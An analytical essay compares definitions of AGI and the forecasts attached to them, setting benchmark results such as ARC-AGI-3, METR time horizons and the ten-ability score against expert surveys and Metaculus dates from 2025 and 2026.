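Coding agents improved soon afterwards. Karpathy had found them little help with an unusual project of his own that autumn, but in late December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He had changed his mind about programming, but he did not give a new date for AGI. OpenAI's figures for 2026 are consistent with both his surprise and his caution, since its agents were working far more hours than its researchers but still often needed the researchers' help.

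Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away, or about 2030 to 2045. He compares it to a very bright 15-year-old who is eager to learn a job, and doesn't expect it to know every job when it is switched on. This makes his goal similar to SAI.

Sutskever's reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practises for 100 and does nearly as well. The second will probably have the better career, but today's models resemble the first. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, similarly told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and learned much more from it.

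The Riemann proof is weak evidence against this argument, because it shows what a model can do after huge amounts of training, while the argument is about how much training a model needs. A stronger objection to Sutskever is that efficiency may matter less than he suggests, since a company has to pay for the 10,000 hours only once and can then run as many copies of the trained model as it can afford. Efficient learning matters most where 10,000 hours of practice aren't available, as when a new employee has to learn how a particular office works.

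Gary Marcus helped to write a 2025 definition that requires AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" (quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues). That is close to Legg's minimal AGI and much easier to meet than Hassabis's standard. Marcus is better known for betting against other people's dates than for giving his own. His bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, over ten difficult tasks, runs until the end of 2027. If Marcus wins, that would show that the most aggressive forecasts were wrong, but AGI could still arrive in 2029.

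Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable when a problem differs from their training data, and that AI needs to combine them with programs that follow explicit rules. A new proof of a famous conjecture looks like strong evidence against the first claim. He could fairly answer that a rule-following program checked every step, so the proof came from the kind of combination he recommends. But that answer gives no reason to expect a long wait, because AI companies already build such combinations and can build more.

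## Has any definition of AGI already been met?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended his press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He had already said so once that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come.

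Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, complained a week after the launch in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Brockman came closest in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold". Taken literally, that is a prediction about public opinion, which a poll could check without any test of the models.

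Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, made a claim that is easier to test. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said he was sure that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. Looking for such things is close to the second stage of Shane Legg's test for minimal AGI, in which a team searches for ordinary thinking tasks that the machine can't do.

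Other researchers have published definitions that include a scale, a test or a list of tasks. Current systems meet some of these definitions and fall well short of others.

### General at any level

The claim that AGI already exists is older than Astra. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that that year's language models were already general, because they could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system that masters it gains access to a much wider range of abilities.

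In humans, reasoning can survive the loss of language. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

By this definition, AGI arrived years ago. But the definition sets no level of ability, so a system that did everything badly would also meet it. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind agreed that ChatGPT was general but gave it the lowest AI grade on their grid, "Emerging". The two groups largely agreed about what the system could do, but disagreed about how much a low grade should count.

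Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first criticism doesn't rule out Astra being AGI, because a human-level machine doesn't have to exceed human abilities. The relevant test is whether Goertzel can do things that Astra can't.

### DeepMind's grid

The "Competent" grade on DeepMind's grid requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which compares AGI definitions, identifies this grade as the closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Morris and colleagues thought no public system had reached it in 2023. They described what a good test would need but didn't build one.

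AGI Society lists OpenAI's own scores for Astra as 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. None of these scores shows how Astra ranks among skilled adults. To judge the AutomationBench score, for example, we would need to know how professionals score on the same test. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication, including some for rival models.

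The grade also depends on how long the tasks are. OpenAI's research agents can finish some jobs that would take a person days, but they have often needed human help with much shorter ones. A system might be Competent at most tasks that take a skilled adult 20 minutes but only Emerging at most tasks that take a week. Astra and its rivals are probably at about those levels, but confirming this would require human scores on both kinds of task.

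### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Gary Marcus helped to write, starts from the tests that psychologists give to people and takes a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides the definition into ten abilities using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and only a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

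Many of the questions are easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, or what the net force is on an object moving at a constant speed (zero). A system must also recall the gist of a film, keep time with a beat and react quickly. The score excludes physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so the team does not offer it as a guide to which jobs AI could do.

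| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total and still scored nothing for storing long-term memories, which means learning new things from experience and keeping them.

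Whether GPT-5 looks more than halfway to AGI depends on how its scores are averaged. As percentages of full marks, they are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Adding them and dividing by ten gives its total of 57. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary average because it allows excellent algebra to make up for having no memory. He proposes a family of averages instead. For *n* scores, the average is

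((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

and the number *p* controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Take a system with just two abilities, scoring 100 and 25. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, 62.5. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, 50, and at *p* = −1 it gives 40. If *p* keeps falling, the result approaches 25, the weaker of the two scores. Fourati's final measure is the mean of all these results between *p* = −1 and *p* = 1. On that measure GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent.

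The formula doesn't work when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces any zero with a floor of one millionth. With this floor, he reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, starting from a slightly higher total of 58. That result depends heavily on the floor. A floor a thousand times smaller would halve it, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about two. If GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent for storing memories instead of zero, its geometric mean would have been about 39 per cent, even though its memory would still have been almost useless.

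Fourati is right that strong abilities shouldn't make up for a missing one, since a brilliant assistant who forgot every client overnight would still be a poor assistant. But the choice of average affects only how far away AGI looks. It can't change whether AGI has arrived, because every average in the family reaches 100 only when all ten abilities do.

He also argues that 24 per cent is more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. The two figures may have been close only because of when he compared them. ARC Prize's *Results* gives GPT-6 a score of 95 per cent on the same puzzles about a year later, and it seems unlikely that overall coherence quadrupled in that time.

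Hendrycks and colleagues scored no model newer than GPT-5, and newer models would surely do better on several rows. Memory is the hardest row to judge. Today's agents write notes to themselves and read them later, which Brockman told Stratechery goes "unreasonably far". He regards it as a detail whether a memory is stored in the network or in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues may disagree, because they designed their tests to stop systems from getting by on "compensatory strategies". A person who formed no new memories but kept a good diary could tell you the plot of last week's film, but she would have more trouble applying a lesson she didn't know she had written down. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, still listed flexible long-term memory and learning on the job among the weaknesses of AI agents in January 2026.

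### A different meaning of "general"

In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in the test scores of 39 AI models. Among the 19 models with results on each of five benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent among people.

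By this measure, AI has become less general as it has improved. On a set of four benchmarks, the single factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among those from late 2024 onwards, when companies began to specialise in reasoning. The second group contains just four models, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The early figure is also high partly because newer models were better than older ones at everything.

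Astra's results fit the pattern of growing specialisation, though. TNW reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave it the same overall score as the model it replaced. But on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around unfamiliar games, its score was eight times its predecessor's.

### Learning a game without instructions

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns tasks that nobody prepared it for. He thinks a system's skills don't show how intelligent it is, because enough training can produce almost any particular skill. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, therefore counts a system as AGI if it can learn anything people can learn, as efficiently as they can.

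ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, rules or stated goals. Players have to explore to work out how each game behaves and what counts as winning, then use what they have learned on harder levels. About 500 members of the public helped set the human standard, and people can solve all the games. The best AI scored 0.26 per cent when the test came out in March, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Event* (2026). Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra a score of either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent.

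The two scores come from running the same model with different software. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every company, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. In the set-up that uses OpenAI's own features, Astra also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets long. The software affected the score more than Astra's reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's set-up, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one.

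Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard set-up, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that set-up.

The higher score seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because the human players didn't have to forget their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to handle the standard set-up. That makes sense if the aim is to test whether the model itself can tell what is worth remembering.

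Astra also learned efficiently, at least by ARC Prize's measure. In OpenAI's set-up, it used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. People still cost far less, however. ARC Prize paid its players about $13 for each game they attempted, while Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than 1,400 attempts.

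The number of moves doesn't measure what each player knew before the game began. Astra had trained on an enormous amount of text, and the human players had a lifetime of handling objects and playing games. Joscha Bach complains that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have. His complaint is about learning before the game, so Astra's use of few moves doesn't answer it.

Other companies have since caught up. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed OpenAI's set-up to score 100 per cent.

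Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra "the best model we've ever tested" in a remark that OpenAI included in its launch post, but the foundation declined to call it AGI. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that full marks would not prove AGI, so its decision was consistent. But the foundation's definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire, and no finite set of games can show that a machine meets it, so the definition has no test that a machine could conclusively pass.

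### The ten tasks in a bet

Marcus responded to Huang by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. According to AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage had agreed that an AI able to do at least eight of them would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Seven of the tasks are things that a capable person or a good professional might do:

- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
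- write short biographies without making things up
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- learn a new video game within minutes or hours
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The other three tasks are a book worthy of a Pulitzer, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel, each with little or no human help. Only seven tasks are ordinary, so a system must complete at least one of these three to reach eight.

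AI has probably come close on two of the seven tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for the video-game task, although its games are much simpler than commercial ones. For the proof task, AGI Society reports that Astra formalised and verified a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for how liquids and gases flow. Biographies and legal briefs look harder. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, Astra's hallucination rate (how often it states false information as if it were true) was 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor. A model that can look up its sources should do better, but a lawyer would still have to check every case it cited.

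The bet therefore sets a much higher standard than the ten-ability definition, although Marcus contributed to both. The definition requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, who would almost certainly never win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel.

### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned in Information Age why economic value should decide what counts as general intelligence, since it leaves out care, responsibility and ethical judgement. The criticism is fair, but a system could still meet OpenAI's definition or fall short of it.

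Aguilera Briones notes that finding out would take an enormous amount of measurement. It is hard to tell whether AI could do a job without trying it in that job. Job losses alone would not settle the question, because a company might replace its staff with a program that does the work worse but far more cheaply.

The evidence on Astra is thin and mixed. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than its predecessor on long pieces of knowledge work, but lower by roughly the same amount on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. A gap of 80 points means that the stronger model would win about 61 per cent of direct comparisons. These tests compare one model with another, so they can't show whether either outperforms people, but the results make Astra's launch an odd time to announce success on the economic test.

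The same argument had already come up in January 2026, when the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 met the charter's definition. Cotra replied in Planned Obsolescence that it couldn't manage a profitable vending machine. She didn't think the dispute was worth much effort, because people interpret phrases such as "virtually all" tasks so differently. She would rather forecast a "self-sufficient AI population", a set of AIs, chips, factories and robots that could keep itself running and growing if every human died. She thinks it might arrive within five years and probably will within ten. Today's AI clearly hasn't reached that point, since people still build and maintain the power stations, mines and chip factories it depends on.

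### What the Riemann proof adds

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is one of AI's greatest achievements so far, but it changes hardly any of these verdicts.

The proof adds nothing to a score on the ten-ability test, because the test's mathematics goes only up to calculus and GPT-5 already had full marks for it in 2025. On DeepMind's grid, the proof is evidence of a very high grade in one field, but a system's overall grade depends on how it performs at most tasks. The proof is also irrelevant to whether AI outperforms people at most paid work, because very few people are paid to prove theorems.

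The proof is some evidence of AGI under Chollet's definition, because Claude had no existing proof to copy and had to go beyond its training. But the definition is about how much a system learns from a given amount of experience, and Claude had far more training in mathematics than a person could get through in a lifetime. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of how efficiently a system learns, even though its games are trivial compared with the proof.

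The proof matters most for Marcus and Brundage's bet, where it could count as the Nobel-worthy discovery. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, and whether an AI that worked under a mathematician's guidance had "little or no" human help. Even if they said yes to both, AI would still need all seven of the ordinary tasks, or another of the prizes, to reach eight. The proof would not meet Demis Hassabis's standard either, since he wants a machine to come up with the conjecture.

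It is also easy to credit one system with what several achieved. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the Navier–Stokes solution, and Astra only formalised and checked it. AGI Society warns against counting such a result as evidence about Astra. The charter's definition may allow the achievements of several systems to count together, because it refers to "systems" in the plural.

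### The verdicts compared

Aguilera Briones carried out a similar exercise with evidence from 2024 and 2025. The paper's DAF-AGI framework rates each type of definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it can be turned into a test, requires breadth, is clear about whether the system must act on its own, specifies a comparison group, and will mean the same thing later. No definition rated high on all five.

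The paper then applied the definitions to a typical claim that AGI had arrived, on the grounds that AI outperformed a well-educated adult at many individual tasks. The last column of this table gives the results.

| Definition | Recent evidence | Met by December 2026? | DAF-AGI, on 2024–2025 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General at any level | Language models could attempt almost any question by 2023 | Yes | Not assessed |
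| Better than a well-educated adult at many chosen tasks | High scores in mathematics, coding and puzzles | Yes | Yes, with a favourable choice of tasks |
| "Competent" on DeepMind's grid | Strong on short tasks, less reliable on long ones | Plausibly for short tasks, probably not for long ones | No, only "Emerging" |
| All ten abilities of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 at 57 per cent, or 24 per cent on Fourati's measure | No, on the published scores | No |
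| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person | 97 to 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 for three companies' models | Not shown, although AI has mastered the test | No |
| Eight of the Marcus–Brundage tasks | Progress on games and proofs | Almost certainly not | Not assessed |
| Outperforming people at most valuable work | Astra improved on long knowledge work but slipped on economically weighted tasks | Not shown | Undecided |

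The biggest change is in learning efficiency. Aguilera Briones rejected the claim under Chollet's definition largely because the best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition had scored only 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. By contrast, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes tests in which at least two members of the public with no special training solved each puzzle. But according to Faisal, the winning score in 2026 was 91.25 per cent, so Aguilera Briones's main evidence is out of date. The case against AGI under this definition now rests on how little of life the tests cover.

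The verdict on the ten abilities has held up better, although it also relies on scores for GPT-5, which is more than a year old. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and did all the ratings in DAF-AGI, and says other people still need to try the framework before anyone can call it reliable. Even so, one of its results explains much of the argument over Astra. "Better than a well-educated adult" can mean better at many tasks that the speaker has picked, or at least as good across the whole range of the adult's abilities. AI met the first standard some time ago. GPT-5, the newest model with a published score on the second, scored zero for forming new long-term memories.

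## How far does the definition alone move the date?

The table below lists the leaders' main forecasts by earliest date. Musk and Legg appear twice because each has given dates for two thresholds.

| Who and when | Threshold | Comparison group | Scope | Stage | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, August 2026 | Whatever OpenAI would call AGI | Unstated | Unstated | Exists inside OpenAI | Unstated | End of 2026 |
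| Musk, August 2026 | Superhuman | Unstated | Anything digital | Exists | "Will" | End of 2027 |
| Amodei, January and February 2026 | Beats Nobel winners, works alone for weeks, runs as millions of copies | The best people in each field | Whatever a remote worker can do | Exists | "A decent chance", rising to 90 per cent | January 2028, rising to 90 per cent by early 2036 |
| Legg (minimal AGI), December 2025 | Typical performance on every task | Typical people | Cognitive tasks | Exists | 50 per cent | 2028 |
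| Hassabis, October 2026 | Every human ability, including new theories of physics | The best in history | Cognitive tasks, sometimes physical ones too | Exists | Unstated | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| LeCun, October 2024 | All human capabilities | Humans in general | Cognitive and physical tasks | Exists | Unstated | About 2029 to 2034, or much later |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Learns as well as a person | A very bright 15-year-old | Learning new jobs | Exists | Unstated | 2030 to 2045 |
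| Musk, July 2026 | More intelligence than humanity in total | All humans together | Unstated | Exists | Unstated | About 2031 |
| Legg (full AGI), December 2025 | Everything human minds can do | The most gifted people | Cognitive tasks | Exists | Unstated | About 2031 to 2034 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | At least as good as a person | Unstated | Any economically valuable task | Exists | Unstated | About 2035 |

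Every date in the table is for when a system will exist, so differences in stage explain none of the spread. Only Amodei and Legg give a percentage, and Amodei's own two dates, one for a "decent chance" and one for 90 per cent, are eight years apart.

People with stricter definitions don't always predict later dates. Amodei's definition requires AI to outperform Nobel laureates, while Legg's minimal AGI only has to match typical people, yet both predict about 2028. Forecasts from different people reflect their beliefs about the technology as well as their definitions, so comparing two dates from the same person better shows the effect of the definition. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Musk expects AI to exceed all of humanity about three and a half years after it masters digital work.

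Two people are a tiny sample, but researchers have also put different definitions to much larger groups.

### Tasks or occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey is the best evidence on how wording affects the answers because it assigned questions at random, so each group should have held similar beliefs about AI.

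A random 1,714 of them predicted the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A random 774 predicted the date of the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. Both questions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

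Grace and colleagues had asked the same questions in 2016 and 2022. These are the combined forecasts from all three surveys:

| Survey | HLMI, 10 per cent chance | HLMI, 50 per cent chance | Full automation, 10 per cent chance | Full automation, 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

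A journalist could truthfully report 2027, 2037, 2047 or 2116, all from the last row, as the researchers' date for machines outdoing people at work. The 2027 and 2047 dates are both for HLMI, and they are 20 years apart only because they use different probabilities.

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is much stranger. If a machine can do every task in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than a surgeon, it is hard to see what is left of the job to automate, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. The gap can't be a fluke of one sample, because it was 77 years in the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, and 104 years in 2022. It therefore measures how much people's answers depend on the question, and is not a forecast of the time between two technological events.

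Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possible ones. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also predict when employers will adopt the machines, despite the instructions. They would then be changing the definition's scope or stage without noticing.

The two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before dating full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs. Thinking about an especially hard job to automate probably made full automation look harder.

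The way the researchers combined answers may have widened the gap further. Each respondent linked three probabilities to three dates, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to those points. They then averaged everyone's curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. If four in ten respondents give full automation almost no chance this century, the other six must average about 83 per cent before the combined forecast reaches 50. A large sceptical minority can therefore push the 50 per cent date back by decades while barely moving the 10 per cent date. This pattern roughly fits the results for full automation.

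### Asking for a year or a probability

The dates also changed with how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. The survey asked half the respondents for the number of years until HLMI had a given probability, such as 50 per cent, and the other half for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, such as 20. Respondents who gave years put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both versions equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

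*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey whose respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2060, also found that framing affected the HLMI forecasts. Framing can affect estimates of small probabilities much more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a study in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. The estimate changed by a factor of 750,000 when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of other events' odds.

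The predicted date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period of rapid AI progress that included ChatGPT's launch. That shift was smaller than the one produced by asking for a probability instead of a year, and much smaller than the one produced by replacing "task" with "occupation".

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one of its kind. I wouldn't rely on its 2047 forecast any more. Respondents thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis three years later. The question required AI to work without further human input, and Alpöge guided Claude, so a strict judge might not count the proof. The survey's evidence about wording is more reliable, because the two groups answered at the same time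 and with the same knowledge.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of AGI. "Weakly general AI" needs broad competence but not human-level ability at everything. *AGI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates, as of February 2026, of about 2027 for the weaker form and 2031 for the stronger one. Sarma and colleagues report a Metaculus AGI forecast of about 2033 in early 2026. These figures predate most of this year's advances, so they are a better guide to the gap between the two forms than to the dates.

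The gap is only about four years, close to the gap Legg and Musk each predict between their own thresholds. The comparison is imperfect because users choose which questions to answer, so the two groups of forecasters may differ.

The forecasters also gave the stronger form a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. A 2027 date attributed to Metaculus could therefore refer to a 50 per cent chance of weak AGI or a 25 per cent chance of something much more capable.

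Sarma and colleagues think that forecasting sites lean towards early dates because they need conditions that someone can check. A site can't settle a question about "everything a person can do", so it picks a narrower list of tasks, which is easier to complete. But Metaculus's forecasts have shifted far more because forecasters changed their minds than they differ between its two questions. In 2020 its median for AGI was about 2070, and it has since moved more than 35 years earlier.

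### The strictest milestone

The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in June 2026. Its survey report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Both groups answered in April and May.

The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The comparison uses professionals' 2025 performance, so the standard does not rise as people start working with better AI. The panel predicted the year in which more than half its members would agree that such a system existed.

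Several of these conditions push the date later than the leaders' dates. A system used only inside OpenAI could satisfy Altman's forecast, but it wouldn't satisfy the panel's until the company sold it. Because the panel's definition requires success in "every occupation", a single one in which AI falls short can delay the date. The institute's own footnote more loosely describes a system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That version raises the comparison group from the 90th percentile to the very best, but doesn't require the system to succeed in every occupation.

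The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50 per cent only when the experts' figure reaches 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 62.5 is 50. The experts' figures were 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, and a straight line between them reaches 62.5 per cent in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but the date without the assumption is probably several years later than 2050.

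In the same month, the same panel also forecast when an AI would reach a much narrower milestone, succeeding 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Changing the milestone therefore moved the date by about 20 years. This gap makes more sense than the one between tasks and occupations, because writing software for a day is much easier than outdoing top professionals in every office job.

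However, the panel underestimated how fast AI would improve. Experts expected the longest task that AI could do at this success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR, which tests AI systems, measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The experts might now bring both dates forward, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### "Most" or "all"

We can isolate the effect of changing the definition by calculating it from a set of invented beliefs. Surveys can't isolate it completely, because their answers also depend on how people react to the question.

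Suppose a definition of AGI lists ten abilities, and a forecaster thinks each is equally likely to arrive at any moment between the start of 2026 and the start of 2036, independently of the others. If the definition requires most of them, meaning more than half, she needs to predict when the sixth will arrive, but if it requires all of them, she needs to predict when the tenth will.

Ten random dates divide the decade into eleven gaps, each averaging 10/11 of a year, or about 11 months. The sixth ability therefore arrives after six gaps, or 5.5 years, in mid-2031. The tenth arrives after ten gaps, or 9.1 years, in early 2035. Changing that one word moves her date by more than three and a half years, even though her beliefs about AI stay the same. A definition that required nine of the ten abilities would give her early 2034.

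The result depends on three assumptions: that the abilities are independent, that they are equally hard, and that there are ten of them.

If one breakthrough delivered every ability at once, "most" and "all" would arrive on the same day. If some abilities are much harder than others, the two dates move further apart. Suppose nine abilities arrive as before, but the tenth, perhaps a robot that can work in any kitchen, is equally likely to come at any time between 2036 and 2056. The average date for "most" slips by only about six months, to the start of 2032, while the average date for "all" moves to 2046. LeCun's complaint that there are still no household robots therefore matters a lot if the definition requires them, but hardly at all if it requires any six abilities out of ten.

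The length of the list matters too. If the forecaster divides the same human abilities into 100 smaller ones and keeps the same assumptions, AI reaches a bare majority of them in early 2031 and the last in late 2035. The more detailed list alone widens the gap between the two dates from 3.6 years to 4.9, which is a good reason to distrust an "all" definition that doesn't come with a list.

### How long a task?

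The length of the tasks AI must complete can also change the predicted date. METR gives AI agents a large set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. For each agent, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

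The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the agent's working time, since an agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Nor does an agent necessarily succeed on half its attempts at each task of that difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

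Suppose a forecaster would accept an AI that can do 8-hour tasks, a day's work, as AGI. Her colleague wants 167 hours, about a working month, and her boss wants 2,000, about a working year. Going from 8 hours to 167 multiplies the length by about 21, which takes 4.4 doublings. Going from 8 to 2,000 multiplies it by 250, which takes 8.0. The delay is the number of doublings times the time each one takes:

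| Time to double | Source of the rate | Delay from 8 to 167 hours | Delay from 8 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | METR's trend for models since 2024 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 3.6 months | Reported for November 2026 | 16 months | 29 months |
| 4 months | Close to METR's trend since 2023 | 18 months | 32 months |
| 7 months | METR's original trend for 2019 to 2025 | 31 months | 56 months |

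The choice of rate matters about as much as the choice of task. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (95 per cent confidence interval 107 to 161) and every 89 days since 2024. METR updated its results again on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

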